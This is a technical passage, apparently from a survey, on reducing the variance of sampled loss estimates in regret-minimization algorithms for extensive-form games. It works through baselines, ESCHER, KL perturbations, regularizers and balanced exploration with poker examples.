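To keep the estimates non-negative, Maiti and colleagues use 1 plus the total loss for each road and 1 minus the total loss for each junction. This adds 3 to the estimated loss of every route with two roads but only 1 to that of a direct road, so the direct road would look better than it is. In the small game, R would have the same advantage because it ends the game sooner. They correct for this by adding 2 for every stage that a route skips, which serves the same purpose as the earlier dummy step for R.

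The final version also adds a small constant to each denominator, which deliberately biases the estimates. For extensive-form games, its regret is of order √(|Z| T log N) with high probability, up to logarithmic factors, even if the opponent adapts between episodes. Here |Z| is the number of endpoints in the player's decision tree and N is the number of plans. The method takes polynomial time per episode, not the linear time that Farina and colleagues had hoped to achieve with such a guarantee.

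## How small probabilities make estimates noisy

In the small game, the estimate for l at x2 is 10 on one path and 0 on the other four, although its mean is 0.6. The second moment, the mean of the squared estimate, measures this noise. The variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean.

### The second moment of an entry

To find the second moment, square each possible value of ĝ(x,a) and weight it by its probability:

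E[ĝ(x,a)²] = Σ p(s) · μ(x,a) · ν(y,b) · ℓ(s,a,b)² / μ(x,a)².

The player's own probability now appears twice in the denominator, and only one of the two factors cancels:

E[ĝ(x,a)²] = (1 / μ(x,a)) · Σ p(s) · ν(y,b) · ℓ(s,a,b)².

The sum is the gradient entry the game would have if every loss were squared. Fiegel and colleagues (2026) derive this formula for a single decision and point out that its value grows without limit as an action's probability goes to zero, unless the action's loss is always 0.

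| Sequence | Gradient entry | Entry with squared losses | Player's entry | Second moment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1, L) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (x1, R) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (x2, l) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.37 |
| (x2, r) | 0.15 | 0.0375 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| (x3, l) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (x3, r) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The second moments sum to about 8.2, and almost three quarters of that comes from (x2, l). If both policies stayed fixed, the player would need nearly 1,600 episodes to reduce the standard deviation of the average estimate for (x2, l) to 0.06, a tenth of the true value.

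External sampling needs no division, and its total second moment, the sum of the third column, is only about 1.3. That part of the noise comes from the opponent's signal, and the rest from the player's own random choices.

The noise also depends on which policy the player evaluates. The estimated loss of the best response, which mostly uses actions the player already favors, has a standard deviation of 0.27. The estimated loss of the plan that plays L, l at x2, and r at x3 has a standard deviation of 2.57.

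Recording the whole loss at the end of the path, instead of step by step, adds noise. In the variant where L incurs an immediate loss of 0.1, the second moments sum to 8.2 with step-by-step recording and 9.9 with end-of-path recording.

Regret bounds reflect this noise. In their 2020 paper on stochastic regret minimization, Farina and colleagues bound the extra regret from using estimates instead of exact gradients. This bound is of order √T, multiplied by a constant that grows with the largest possible estimate. The largest estimate is the game's payoff range for external sampling, and that range divided by the smallest entry of the sampling policy for outcome sampling. Another of their bounds depends mainly on the variance, and the largest estimate appears only in a term that hardly grows with T.

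Experiments by Farina and colleagues suggest that noise affects some learning rules more than others. With external sampling, follow the regularized leader did about as well as counterfactual regret minimization or better in all five games. With outcome sampling, counterfactual regret minimization was clearly better in two of four games, and the results were close in the other two. The researchers tried only four learning rates, and they suspect that the higher variance makes follow the regularized leader and mirror descent more sensitive to that choice.

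### Long games

Each move the player makes divides the weight by the probability of the chosen action. If the player picks between two equally likely actions at every move, the weight is 1,024 after 10 moves and about a million after 20. Moves by chance and the opponent don't change the weight, so it grows only with the number of decisions the player makes.

Suppose a player makes 10 such moves with no signals in between, and the loss is 1 at each of the 1,024 endings. Every gradient entry at an ending is 1, and its estimate has a second moment of 1,024, so the second moments add up to about a million. A sampling policy suited to the shape of the tree can reduce the largest weight in some games, but not in this one, because at least one of the 1,024 endings must have a probability of 1/1,024 or less.

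### When most runs miss the action

Suppose the player again plays l at x2 with a probability of only 0.002, which gives (x2, l) an entry of 0.001. The estimate is then 1,000 in 0.06% of episodes and 0 in the rest, and averages over 1,000 episodes look like this:

| Episodes with l at x2 | Share of runs | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0 |
| 1 | 33% | 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 2 |
| 3 or more | 2% | 3 or more |

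No run gives the correct average of 0.6, and more than half give 0. In the runs that give 0, l looks better than r, which has a true entry of 0.15 and a fairly accurate estimate because the player chooses r often. The player would need about 12,000 episodes to reduce the standard deviation of the average to half the gap between the two actions' true entries.

A learning rule also updates the player's strategy before the average settles. In Exp3 with a learning rate of 0.01, a single estimate of 1,000 multiplies the action's probability by exp(−10), or about 0.00005. After one bad result, the player almost stops choosing the action, and the next time they try it, the estimate will be in the millions. A smaller learning rate prevents this but also slows learning from all the other actions.

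### Predicting the loss first

The player can reduce the noise without adding bias by predicting the loss of each action before the episode. Statisticians call such a correction a control variate, and in reinforcement learning the prediction is known as a baseline. Write b for the predicted loss of an action and q for the probability of choosing it at the current information set. The estimate is

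b + (loss − b) / q if the player chooses the action, and b if the player chooses another one.

Only the prediction error, loss − b, gets the large weight 1/q. The estimate's mean is b + q · (loss − b) / q, which equals the loss for any b that doesn't depend on the current draw.

At x2, for example, l has probability 0.2 and a loss of 1. With a prediction of 0.9, the estimate is 0.9 + 0.1 / 0.2 = 1.4 when the player chooses l and 0.9 when they choose r. The mean is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, which equals the true loss. Without a prediction, the estimate would be 5 or 0. The prediction reduces the variance from 4 to 0.04, because the prediction's error is a tenth of the loss and the variance is proportional to the square of that error.

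A poor prediction increases the variance. The loss for r is 0.25, so predicting 0.9 gives an error of 0.65, which is larger than the loss itself and makes the variance almost seven times as high.

These are estimates of the loss once the player is at x2. To get the gradient entry, the player must still divide by 0.5, the probability of L, and record 0 in episodes that don't reach x2. The estimate for (x2, l) is then 2.8 after L, u, l and 1.8 after L, u, r. Its mean is 0.06 × 2.8 + 0.24 × 1.8 = 0.6, and its second moment is about 1.25 instead of 6. Even a perfect prediction would only lower the second moment to 1.2, because the player would still record 2 in 30% of episodes and 0 in the rest. To fill in a prediction for the episodes that don't reach x2, the player would have to know how often the opponent sends u.

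How much a baseline helps also depends on what information it can use. Suppose the player with a pair of kings faces a bet and calls with probability 0.25. The loss from calling is 1 against a strong hand and 0 against a weak one, and averages 0.68. Without a baseline, the variance of the estimated loss from calling is 2.26. A constant baseline of 0.68 reduces it to 0.87. A baseline that uses the opponent's cards can predict the loss exactly for each hand, which reduces the variance to 0.22. The remaining variance comes only from the deal and the opponent's bluffing. Only a program that plays both sides can use such a baseline.

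Even with a baseline, every action needs positive probability. If the player never chooses l at x2, the formula returns the prediction of 0.9 every time the player reaches x2. The gradient entry then averages 0.54 instead of 0.6, and the player never collects data that could correct the prediction.

### Baselines in counterfactual regret minimization

*Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization (VR-MCCFR)* applies this idea at every step of a sampled path. Working backward from the end, the method corrects the value of each action, averages the corrected values weighted by the current policy, and passes the average back to the previous step, where it corrects it again. The estimates stay unbiased, and a correction near the end of the path reduces the noise at every earlier step.

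The paper's worked example is a hand of Kuhn poker, scored in payoffs, so higher numbers are better. The first player holds the king and bets against the queen. The opponent folds with probability 0.75, which pays the first player 1, and calls with probability 0.25, which pays 2, so the bet has an expected value of 1.25. The program samples each response with probability 0.5 and has baselines of −2 for a fold and 1 for a call. If it samples the call, the corrected value of calling is 1 + (2 − 1) / 0.5 = 3, and the estimated value of the bet is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 3 = −0.75. This estimate makes the bet look like a mistake even though the first player won 2 in the sampled hand.

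Sampling the fold would give 3.25, and the two estimates average 1.25, so there is no bias. But without a baseline, the two estimates would be 1 and 1.5. The baseline for folding is so far off that it makes the estimate much noisier, and a program has to learn good baselines before it benefits from them.

In VR-MCCFR, each action's baseline starts at zero and is a running average of that action's corrected values, with half of the weight on the latest one. When the program doesn't sample an action, it averages in the old baseline, which leaves the baseline unchanged, so an action it never samples would keep a baseline of zero.

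The experiments used Leduc poker with uniformly random sampling and 100 runs. To measure variance, the program drew 1,000 alternative paths at each information set it visited. Baselines reduced the variance by about three orders of magnitude but made convergence only about ten times as fast, presumably because other factors also slow convergence. For example, each iteration still updates only part of the tree.

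The gain was larger with CFR+, a variant that resets negative accumulated regrets to zero. CFR+ is faster than the ordinary method when it can go through the whole tree, but it had not worked well with sampling. With baselines, it took one million iterations to reach a level of exploitability that took plain sampling about 250 million. A version with perfect baselines was much better at first, but the learned baselines were nearly as good by the end of the million iterations. The improvement was very small when corrected values were not passed up the path, or when each information set had one baseline instead of one per action.

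### Baselines from a neural network

A table of baselines works in Leduc poker, but a larger game has too many information sets to visit each one. Deep CFR, an earlier method, trains a neural network to predict regrets at information sets it may never have seen. It relies on external sampling and therefore on a simulator. Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020), in *DREAM*, wanted to do the same with only one sampled action per decision. Doing this without baselines worked poorly, so they trained a second network to predict the value of each action and used its predictions as baselines. (The printed formula subtracts the weighted error instead of adding it, which would cause bias, but the formula it builds on has the correct sign.)

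DREAM uses baselines only for the players' actions. A baseline for chance moves would require the probabilities of those moves, which a learner without a model of the game doesn't have. The baseline network takes both players' private cards as input, so it suits a program that plays against itself.

The baselines reduce the noise from later choices, but training still weights each data point by one over the player's own probability of reaching the information set. The regret bound that Steinberger and colleagues prove therefore grows as (A/ε)^d, however good the baselines are. Here A is the number of actions, ε is the share of random exploration and d is the largest number of decisions the player makes in an episode. With three actions and ε = 0.5, this factor is 1,296 for four decisions and about 60 million for ten.

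In tests on Leduc poker, DREAM, which learns without a simulator, matched a version of Deep CFR that used one. Steinberger and colleagues let both methods visit about the same number of game states per iteration to make the comparison fair. DREAM also needed about a hundredth as many samples in Leduc as neural fictitious self-play, an older method that learns without a simulator. It reached much lower exploitability than that method in Flop Hold'em, a poker game with a full deck and two betting rounds. Calculating exact exploitability in Flop Hold'em takes too much computation, so they trained another program to beat each policy, which gives a lower bound. Each result comes from only three runs.

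### Using learned values without importance weights

*ESCHER* removes both sources of large weights. It uses the predicted values as the estimate, without correcting them with the observed loss, and doesn't divide by the probability of reaching the information set.

Suppose the predicted values at x2 are correct: 1 for l and 0.25 for r. The current policy then has an average loss of 0.4 there. Whenever the program reaches x2, it records a regret of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 for not playing l and 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 for not playing r, whichever action it sampled. If it chooses L half the time, it reaches x2 in 30% of episodes, and the recorded regret for l averages −0.18. The correct counterfactual regret is 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36. The recorded average is half of that because the program has not divided by the probability of choosing L.

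This factor of one half does no harm as long as it stays constant, because it applies to both actions at x2 and regret matching uses only the ratios between regrets. If the program were more likely to sample L in some episodes than in others, those episodes would count for more. ESCHER therefore keeps the updating player's sampling policy fixed, and in the experiments that policy picks actions uniformly at random.

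Small probabilities still slow learning. If the sampling policy reaches an information set once in a thousand episodes, the program updates it only that often, and by a small amount rather than a huge one. The regret bound in *ESCHER* is therefore inversely proportional to the smallest probability with which the player's own sampling choices reach any information set. In a long game, this factor can be as large as the one in DREAM's bound.

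### What wrong values cost

A more serious problem with ESCHER is that its estimates are biased when the predicted values are wrong. Suppose the network predicts a loss of 0.1 for l at x2 instead of 1. The estimated loss of l is then lower than that of r, so the program records a positive regret for not playing l each time it reaches x2, and more episodes with the same prediction reinforce the mistake. If the program used 0.1 as a baseline instead, the estimate for l would be 4.6 when it chooses l and 0.1 when it doesn't. The bad prediction would make this estimate noisier, but the mean would still be 1.

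The paper's appendix adds |S|ε to the regret to account for such errors, where |S| is the number of the player's information sets and ε is the largest error. But an error that persists affects every episode, so the term for T episodes should apparently be |S|εT. The average regret then may not go to zero, and the policies may stop improving at a distance from equilibrium that depends on the network's accuracy.

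The network also needs data about actions that the current policy avoids. In the experiments, this data comes from mixing a small amount of uniform random play into the policies while training the values. Like DREAM's baseline, the value function depends on the full state of the game, including what the opponent sees, so learning it requires more than trajectory feedback from a real opponent.

### How much the variance falls

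*ESCHER* compares its regret estimates with those of DREAM and two intermediate methods. One adds back DREAM's baseline correction, which divides the prediction error by the probability of the sampled action. The other adds back the reach weights, which divide by the probability of reaching the information set. The games are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players don't see each other's moves. The table gives the variance of all the regret estimates within each iteration, averaged over the first five iterations.

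| Game | ESCHER | With baseline correction | With reach weights | With both (DREAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.26 | 41 | 14 million | 46 million |
| Dark Hex, 4 × 4 | 0.18 | 130 | 310 million | 280 million |
| Dark Hex, 5 × 5 | 0.13 | 330 | 200,000 | 530 million |

Most of the variance comes from the reach weights. However, part of the difference between ESCHER and DREAM comes from scale, because ESCHER estimates each regret multiplied by the probability that the sampling player's own choices lead to that information set. If that probability is 1/1,000, converting ESCHER's estimates to DREAM's scale would multiply their variance by a million. The variance figures also include real differences between the regrets at different information sets, so they are not the variance of any single estimate.

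Still, ESCHER played much better in large games. It was about as good as DREAM and neural fictitious self-play in phantom tic-tac-toe, but it beat both in 5 × 5 Dark Hex and won more than 90% of its matches against each in dark chess, where players see only part of the board. The other two were no better than random play in dark chess, though DREAM had fewer training steps because of memory limits. None of the programs could play dark chess well, since their networks received only the current observation.

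ESCHER's advantage seems to depend on the use of neural networks. When the programs stored everything in tables and had access to exact values, ESCHER's variance was again orders of magnitude lower in Leduc poker, Battleship and Liar's Dice, but its exploitability was only competitive with that of DREAM and plain outcome sampling. *ESCHER* conjectures that extremely variable targets make a network's training unstable, whereas a table averages them.

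### A term that needs no estimate

Some learning rules change the payoffs to help the last iterate converge. They add a perturbation that pulls each policy towards a fixed anchor policy, and this perturbation can itself be a source of noise. Masaka, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, compare two versions for follow the regularized leader. They are named after the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If an action has probability π under the current policy and σ under the anchor, the two versions add the following to its payoff, multiplied by a strength parameter:

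- KL: log(σ / π)
- reverse KL: (σ − π) / π

At x2, the current policy π gives l and r probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the anchor σ gives each 0.5. The reverse-KL terms are 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 for l and −0.3 / 0.8 = −0.375 for r. Their average under π is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.375 = 0. The average is zero for every policy, because multiplying each term by π leaves σ − π, and both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The KL terms are about 0.92 for l and −0.47 for r, and their average under π is about −0.19.

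The difference matters one step earlier, at x1, because the value of L should include the perturbations that follow it. With reverse KL, these average to zero, so the program can leave them out. With KL, they average 0.6 × (−0.19), or about −0.12 (the average at x3 is zero because the policy there equals the anchor). A program that samples one path has to estimate this average. If it chooses L half the time, it records −0.39 after L and u, and 0 otherwise.

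Masaka and colleagues prove that when the sampled path includes a given point, the reverse-KL estimator's estimate of the current and later perturbations equals their true value. The estimator has zero conditional variance in this sense. The losses still need importance weights and are as noisy as before, and whether the path reaches that point is just as random. The whole estimate is unbiased for the perturbed payoffs rather than the original ones.

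The theorem also doesn't show that reverse KL has less noise overall. If l had a probability of 0.001, its reverse-KL term would be 499, compared with about 6.2 for KL. The program can calculate the 499 exactly when it reaches x2, but it records 0 in all other episodes, so the contribution varies widely from episode to episode.

Masaka and colleagues tested the KL and reverse KL versions with outcome sampling in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, and two sizes each of Goofspiel and Liar's Dice, with ten runs per game. Both had much lower exploitability in the last iterate than the same rule without perturbation. KL was slightly better in most games, but reverse KL was clearly better in Leduc. Reverse KL was also better in Leduc without sampling noise, when the programs went through the whole tree, so lower variance can't be the only reason for its advantage there.

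A second experiment isolated the effect of sampling in Kuhn poker. The two versions used strengths that gave them the same exploitability with full traversals (for example, 0.05 for reverse KL and about 0.01 for KL), then switched to outcome sampling. At the lowest strength they did equally well. After 500,000 iterations, reverse KL was slightly better at a strength of 0.1 and clearly better at 0.2. This supports the idea that the exact term helps, though only in one very small game.

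In a further comparison with outcome sampling, Masaka and colleagues found that the average policies of CFR and CFR+ had lower exploitability than those of the perturbed rules. In the last iterate, both perturbed rules beat CFR, but CFR+, which uses no perturbation, matched or beat them in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice.

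## Learning rules that keep every action in play

A player can give every action positive probability by using a suitable regularizer, mixing exploration into the policy, or collecting data with a separate, fixed policy. With the right regularizer, the player doesn't have to play badly on purpose, but the probabilities can still get arbitrarily close to zero.

### What happens near zero

Suppose the gambler picks red with probability 0.8 and blue with probability 0.2, and has just lost 0.6 on blue. The estimate is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for blue and 0 for red. Mirror descent now looks for the policy w′ that minimizes D(w′, w) + η⟨ĝ, w′⟩. If every probability in that policy is positive, the slope of the regularizer satisfies

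new slope = old slope − η · estimate − c

for each action, where c is the same for all actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows the slopes for three regularizers, and blue's new probability after a loss of 0.6 with η = 0.2.

| Regularizer | Slope at probability p | Slope near zero | Blue, starting from 0.2 | Blue, starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared length | p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
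| Entropy, Σ p log p | 1 + log p | minus infinity | 0.121 | 0.00000006 |
| Log-barrier, −Σ log p | −1/p | minus infinity | 0.180 | 0.0089 |

With entropy or the log-barrier, blue's probability can reach zero only if its slope falls to minus infinity, which can't happen in a finite number of steps because the estimates are finite. With half the squared length, the slope is 0 when the probability is zero. The equation then gives blue a probability of −0.1, and the nearest valid policy never plays it.

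*Local and Adaptive Mirror Descents in Extensive-Form Games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2024) allows only Legendre regularizers, whose slope grows without limit at the edge of their domain.

Entropy and the log-barrier still treat rare actions differently. Under entropy, a loss ℓ on an action with probability p multiplies that probability by exp(−ηℓ/p) before rescaling, a factor close to zero when p is small. With the log-barrier, the new probability p′ satisfies 1/p′ = (1 + ηℓ)/p + c, so the probability falls by a factor of about 1 + ηℓ, here 1.12, however small it was. Fiegel and colleagues (2026) prove that with a small enough learning rate, a log-barrier step at most doubles or halves any probability.

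On a tree, their log-barrier sums −log μ(x,a) over all sequences, and each update can change the policy everywhere. The time per episode is therefore at least proportional to the number of sequences, and they leave open whether a faster method exists. The usual choice for trees is the dilated entropy, which weights the entropy of the action probabilities at each information set by the probability that the player's own choices lead there. With this choice, the player can compute the update from the end of the path upwards and leave the rest of the tree unchanged.

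### Local norms

The regularizer also determines how much a large estimate costs the player. For a single decision with A actions, non-negative estimates and the entropy regularizer, Bai and colleagues restate a standard bound on the regret measured with the estimated losses:

(log A) / η + (η/2) Σ p(a) · ĝ(a)²,

where the sum runs over all episodes and actions, and p and ĝ change from episode to episode. The first term is the cost of starting from the uniform policy. The second is the cost of noise, and each squared estimate in it has the action's probability as a factor. Since ĝ(a)² averages ℓ(a)²/p(a), the probability cancels, and the sum over actions averages at most A per episode. With the best learning rate, the bound becomes √(2AT log A), or about 167 for the gambler over 10,000 rounds. It doesn't depend on how small the probabilities become.

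A weighted sum of squares like this one is the square of a local norm, a measure of length that depends on the current policy. Each weight is one over the second derivative of the regularizer. The second derivative is 1 for half the squared length, 1/p for entropy, and 1/p² for the log-barrier, so the weights are 1, p, and p². The more sharply a regularizer curves near zero, the less a large estimate changes the probability of a rare action.

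The same weights apply on a tree if the regularizer is the sum of w log w or −log w over the entries w of the sequence-form policy. The dilated entropy has a more complicated local norm because its terms also depend on the probability of reaching each information set. The table shows the squared norms for the five paths of the small game under the original policy.

| Path | Probability | Estimate | Squared | Squared × μ | Squared × μ² |
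|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| L, u, l | 0.06 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| L, u, r | 0.24 | 0.625 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| L, v, l | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L, v, r | 0.1 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | | | 8.19 | 1.29 | 0.30 |

If the player lowers the probability of l at x2 from 0.2 to 0.002, the estimate on the path L, u, l rises to 1,000. Its square is 1,000,000, which adds 600 to the average of the unweighted squares. Weighted by μ, the square is 1,000 when the path occurs, but it still adds only 0.6 to the average. Weighted by μ², the square is still 1 when the path occurs.

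The last column cannot exceed 1 in this game, because μ² · (ℓ/μ)² = ℓ². With H steps per episode and losses between 0 and 1, the squared norm is at most H for each player. Fiegel and colleagues state a bound of 2H on the norm for both players together, but their proof bounds the squared norm by 2H, which is stronger.

They first sketch their convergence argument for ordinary gradient descent, where it needs a bound on the average unweighted square, an assumption they call unrealistic. Entropy gives a bound that holds on average, which is enough to bound pseudoregret. The log-barrier gives one that holds in every episode, which helps them prove that the last iterate converges with high probability.

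### One coin per episode

Local norms limit how far an estimate moves the policy, but they don't make the estimate more accurate. An action with probability 0.002 still goes untried in most episodes. To learn about it sooner, the player has to choose it with a higher probability than the learning rule assigns.

Lanctot and colleagues suggested keeping every action in play by choosing a random action with some small probability ε at every decision. Farina and Sandholm point out that the resulting lower limit on path probabilities shrinks like ε to the power of the depth. If a player makes 10 decisions between two actions and explores at each with probability 0.1, every action has a probability of at least 0.05, but a path of 10 such actions might have a probability of only 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The player also explores at least once in 65% of episodes.

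If the player instead decides once per episode whether to explore, and picks every action at random when exploring, each path has a probability of at least 0.1 / 1,024, or about one in ten thousand. This minimum is a billion times higher, even though the player explores in only 10% of episodes.

Farina and Sandholm's algorithm uses a separate regret-minimizing rule, such as regret matching, at each information set. The player creates each rule on first reaching its information set.

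1. The player tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability β.
2. After heads, the player follows an exploring policy for the whole episode. After tails, they follow the recommendations of the local learners.
3. At the end, the player divides the payoff by their own probability of the path, averaged over the two policies with weights β and 1 − β.
4. The player passes the result back up the path and updates the local learners there.

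The exploration rate is β = min(1, k · t^(−1/4)), where k is a positive constant. With this rate, the regret is at most of order T^(3/4) with high probability, even if the opponent adapts between episodes and the player doesn't know the tree in advance.

The exponent 3/4 comes from balancing noise in the estimates against losses from exploration. With a constant exploration rate β, the estimates can be as large as a constant times 1/β, and the noise adds regret of order √T/β. Exploration adds up to βT more, since the player may lose up to 1 more in each exploring episode. For 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants, the noise and exploration terms are 10,000 and 100 at a rate of 0.01, 1,000 and 1,000 at 0.1, and 200 and 5,000 at 0.5. The best rate is T^(−1/4), which makes both terms equal to T^(3/4). A rate that falls like t^(−1/4) achieves the same order without requiring the player to know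 T.

This is worse than the √T that the entropy bound gave for a single decision, because Farina and Sandholm's proof uses the largest possible estimate instead of a weighted average of squares. For some local learners, the bound also doesn't weight each squared estimate by the action's probability p(a). Bai and colleagues' bound for regret matching uses the factor (A · p(a) + 1)/2 instead. This factor is at least one half however rare the action is, so regret matching depends on exploration to keep the estimates small.

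With regret of order T^(3/4), the exploitability gap of the average policies shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. With regret of order √T, it would take four times as many. Farina and Sandholm left open whether a better exponent was possible for an unknown tree. Kozuno and colleagues reached regret of order √T in the same year by accepting a small bias in the estimates.

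Farina and Sandholm tested their algorithm on Kuhn and Leduc poker, using the version that mixes the two policies at each decision instead of tossing one coin. They ran each method five times and compared the algorithm with neural fictitious self-play, two policy-gradient methods, and online outcome sampling with exploration at each decision. Their algorithm reached the lowest exploitability in both games, often by a factor of two to four.

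They chose k = 10 after trying four values, so the player explores in all of the first 10,000 episodes and in about 32% of episodes after a million. The exploitability figures don't include the losses from this exploration, because the average policy that the algorithm returns contains only the local learners' recommendations. The experiments are therefore good evidence for computing an equilibrium this way, but they provide little evidence about how much a player would lose while learning.

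### Balanced exploration

So far, the exploring policy has picked every action with equal probability. This works poorly when some branches of the tree are much longer than others. Suppose the player can stop or continue at each of 10 decisions. If both options have probability one half, the player reaches the end of the longest path once in 1,024 episodes on average, even though the player's choices can lead to only 11 endings.

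In their 2020 paper on stochastic regret minimization, Farina and colleagues propose choosing actions in proportion to the number of final sequences below them, where a final sequence is one after which the player makes no more decisions. At the first decision, 10 of the 11 final sequences follow "continue", so the player continues with probability 10/11. At the next decision the probability is 9/10, and so on down to 1/2. Multiplying these gives the longest path a probability of 1/11, the same as every other ending. In general, this balanced policy gives every sequence a probability of at least one over the number of sequences, so no importance weight is larger than the number of sequences.

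Balancing can make the smallest probability lower than it is under uniform play. In the small game, four final sequences lie below L and one is R itself, so the balanced policy chooses L with probability 0.8 and R with probability 0.2. Its smallest entry is 0.2, compared with 0.25 for uniform play. Uniform play does better here because the signal determines whether L leads to x2 or x3, so the full probability of L carries over to both and is not divided between them.

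Bai and colleagues use a separate balanced policy for each layer of the tree, where layer h contains the information sets at the player's h-th step. Before layer h, the policy for that layer picks each action in proportion to the number of layer-h information sets that follow it. From layer h on, it picks all actions with equal probability.

Suppose the player has two actions at the root, "narrow" and "wide". The opponent's reply to narrow always leads to the same information set, while the reply to wide leads to one of nine, and each of these ten sets has two actions. The balanced policy for the lower layer chooses narrow with probability 0.1 and wide with probability 0.9, then each action at the next set with probability 0.5. Multiplying these probabilities gives entries of 0.05 after narrow and 0.45 after wide, compared with 0.25 everywhere under uniform play.

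One can compare an exploring policy with a policy μ that the player might want to learn about by dividing each entry of μ by the corresponding entry of the exploring policy and summing the ratios over the layer. A large sum means that μ puts weight on sequences that the exploring policy rarely plays.

| Policy μ | Sum under balanced exploration | Sum under uniform exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Always narrow | 1 × 1/0.05 = 20 | 1 × 1/0.25 = 4 |
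| Always wide | 9 × 1/0.45 = 20 | 9 × 1/0.25 = 36 |

A policy that always plays wide can reach nine information sets, so its entries at the lower layer add up to 9 instead of 1. Under balanced exploration, the sum is 20 for every policy, including mixtures of narrow and wide. Bai and colleagues prove that this sum always equals the number of information sets in the layer times the number of actions, here 10 × 2. Under uniform exploration, the worst case is 36, and it can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

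Balancing lowers the worst-case sum but raises the largest importance weight from 4 to 20, because the player now tries narrow only a tenth of the time. Uniform exploration would be better if the player mostly needed to learn about narrow. Balancing protects a player who doesn't know in advance which part of the tree will matter.

To build these policies, the player has to know how many information sets lie below each action, but not the losses or the probabilities of chance moves. Bai and colleagues consider this a mild requirement, since one pass through the tree can count them. Farina and Sandholm also allow rough guesses or uniform exploration, because their player discovers the tree during play and can't count its endings in advance. In their poker experiments, uniform exploration did almost exactly as well as exploration based on the true number of endings. Every method in the 2020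 paper's outcome-sampling experiments used the balanced policy, so those experiments don't show how much balancing helps.

Bai and colleagues also build balanced policies into the regularizer of their Balanced OMD algorithm, whose regret has nearly the best possible dependence on the size of the game. Their Balanced CFR algorithm uses balanced policies to collect data for counterfactual regret minimization. In each round, the player plays one episode per layer, following that layer's balanced policy down to the layer and the current policy afterwards. The player then divides the remaining loss by the balanced policy's entry.

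In the small game, this takes two episodes. In one, the player chooses L or R with equal probability and then follows the current policy, which gives an estimate of the total loss from that choice. In the other, the player chooses L with probability 2/3 (R's dummy step counts as one information set) and then each action at x2 or x3 with probability 1/2. No divisor is below 1/3, so no estimate exceeds 3, compared with 10 when the player follows the current policy throughout.

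### A sampling policy that never changes

In Balanced CFR, the policies that decide which parts of the tree the player explores stay the same throughout learning. *Local and Adaptive Mirror Descents* completely separates the sampling policy from the policy being learned. Each round has two episodes. In one, the player uses a fixed sampling policy against the opponent's current policy and learns from the result. In the other, the player uses their current policy while the opponent samples and learns.

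The learned policy no longer has to explore, so it can quickly move towards the actions that look best. The player also knows the largest importance weight before the first episode, because the weights divide by the sampling policy's probabilities, which learning can't shrink.

Fiegel and colleagues measure the quality of a sampling policy by κ, the maximum over all policies of the sum from the table, taken across all layers. With high probability, the regret of the learned policies exceeds their estimated regret (or zero, if the estimate is negative) by at most 4√(ιHκT), where ι is a logarithmic factor. The sampling policy must give every sequence a positive probability, because otherwise κ would be infinite.

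The policy with the smallest κ picks each action with probability proportional to the number of actions in its subtree, counting the action itself. In the example with narrow and wide, narrow's subtree contains 3 actions and wide's contains 19, so this policy picks them with probabilities 3/22 and 19/22. This gives κ = 22, the total number of actions in the tree. Uniform sampling gives κ = 38, which makes the error term about 31% larger.

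A fixed sampling policy also lets the player remove most of the importance weight. ESCHER does this for regret matching, which depends only on the ratios between regrets. The scale matters in mirror descent, because larger losses move the policy further. Fiegel and colleagues therefore put that part of the weight into the regularizer of their algorithm, LocalOMD. At information set x, the regularizer multiplies the distance between the old and new policies by 1/(η · μˢ(x)), where μˢ(x) is the probability that the sampling policy's own choices lead to x. The estimated losses at x contain the same factor 1/μˢ(x), so it cancels when the player computes the update.

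Suppose the sampling policy in the small game is uniform, the learning rate is 0.1 and the regularizer is the dilated entropy. After the path L, u, l, the full importance-sampling estimate would be 1 / 0.25 = 4, but LocalOMD divides only by the sampling probability of l at x2 and gets 1 / 0.5 = 2. This lowers the learned probability of l from 0.2 to about 0.17. LocalOMD then passes a loss of about 0.37 up to x1, slightly less than the old policy's average loss of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 because it accounts for the update at x2. It divides this loss by the sampling probability of L to get 0.37 / 0.5 = 0.74, which lowers the learned probability of L from 0.5 to about 0.48.

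Fiegel and colleagues say the local losses are at most of order HA, where A is the largest number of actions at any information set, while the weights for whole paths can reach about A^H. The HA bound can't hold for every sampling policy, because LocalOMD still divides by the sampling probability of the last action. In the example with narrow and wide, the best sampling policy chooses narrow with probability 3/22, so a loss of 1 there becomes more than 7. This scaled loss grows with the number of information sets below wide, while HA stays at 4. Fiegel and colleagues expect the smaller losses to matter most for neural networks, which very noisy training data can destabilize, but they tested LocalOMD only with tables. They prove that the regret of the learned policies is of order √(κT), up to factors that depend on H and logarithms.

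The experiments compared LocalOMD with Balanced CFR and with Balanced FTRL, an earlier method in which players learn from episodes played with their current policies. The games were Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, with five runs each. LocalOMD consistently beat Balanced CFR, mainly because Balanced CFR needs a separate episode for each layer. Balanced FTRL did better than LocalOMD in Liar's Dice and worse in Leduc poker. Loss estimates varied less in the methods with fixed sampling, but this didn't always lead to a lower exploitability gap. The comparison counted all episodes, which put LocalOMD at a disadvantage because it plays two episodes per update.

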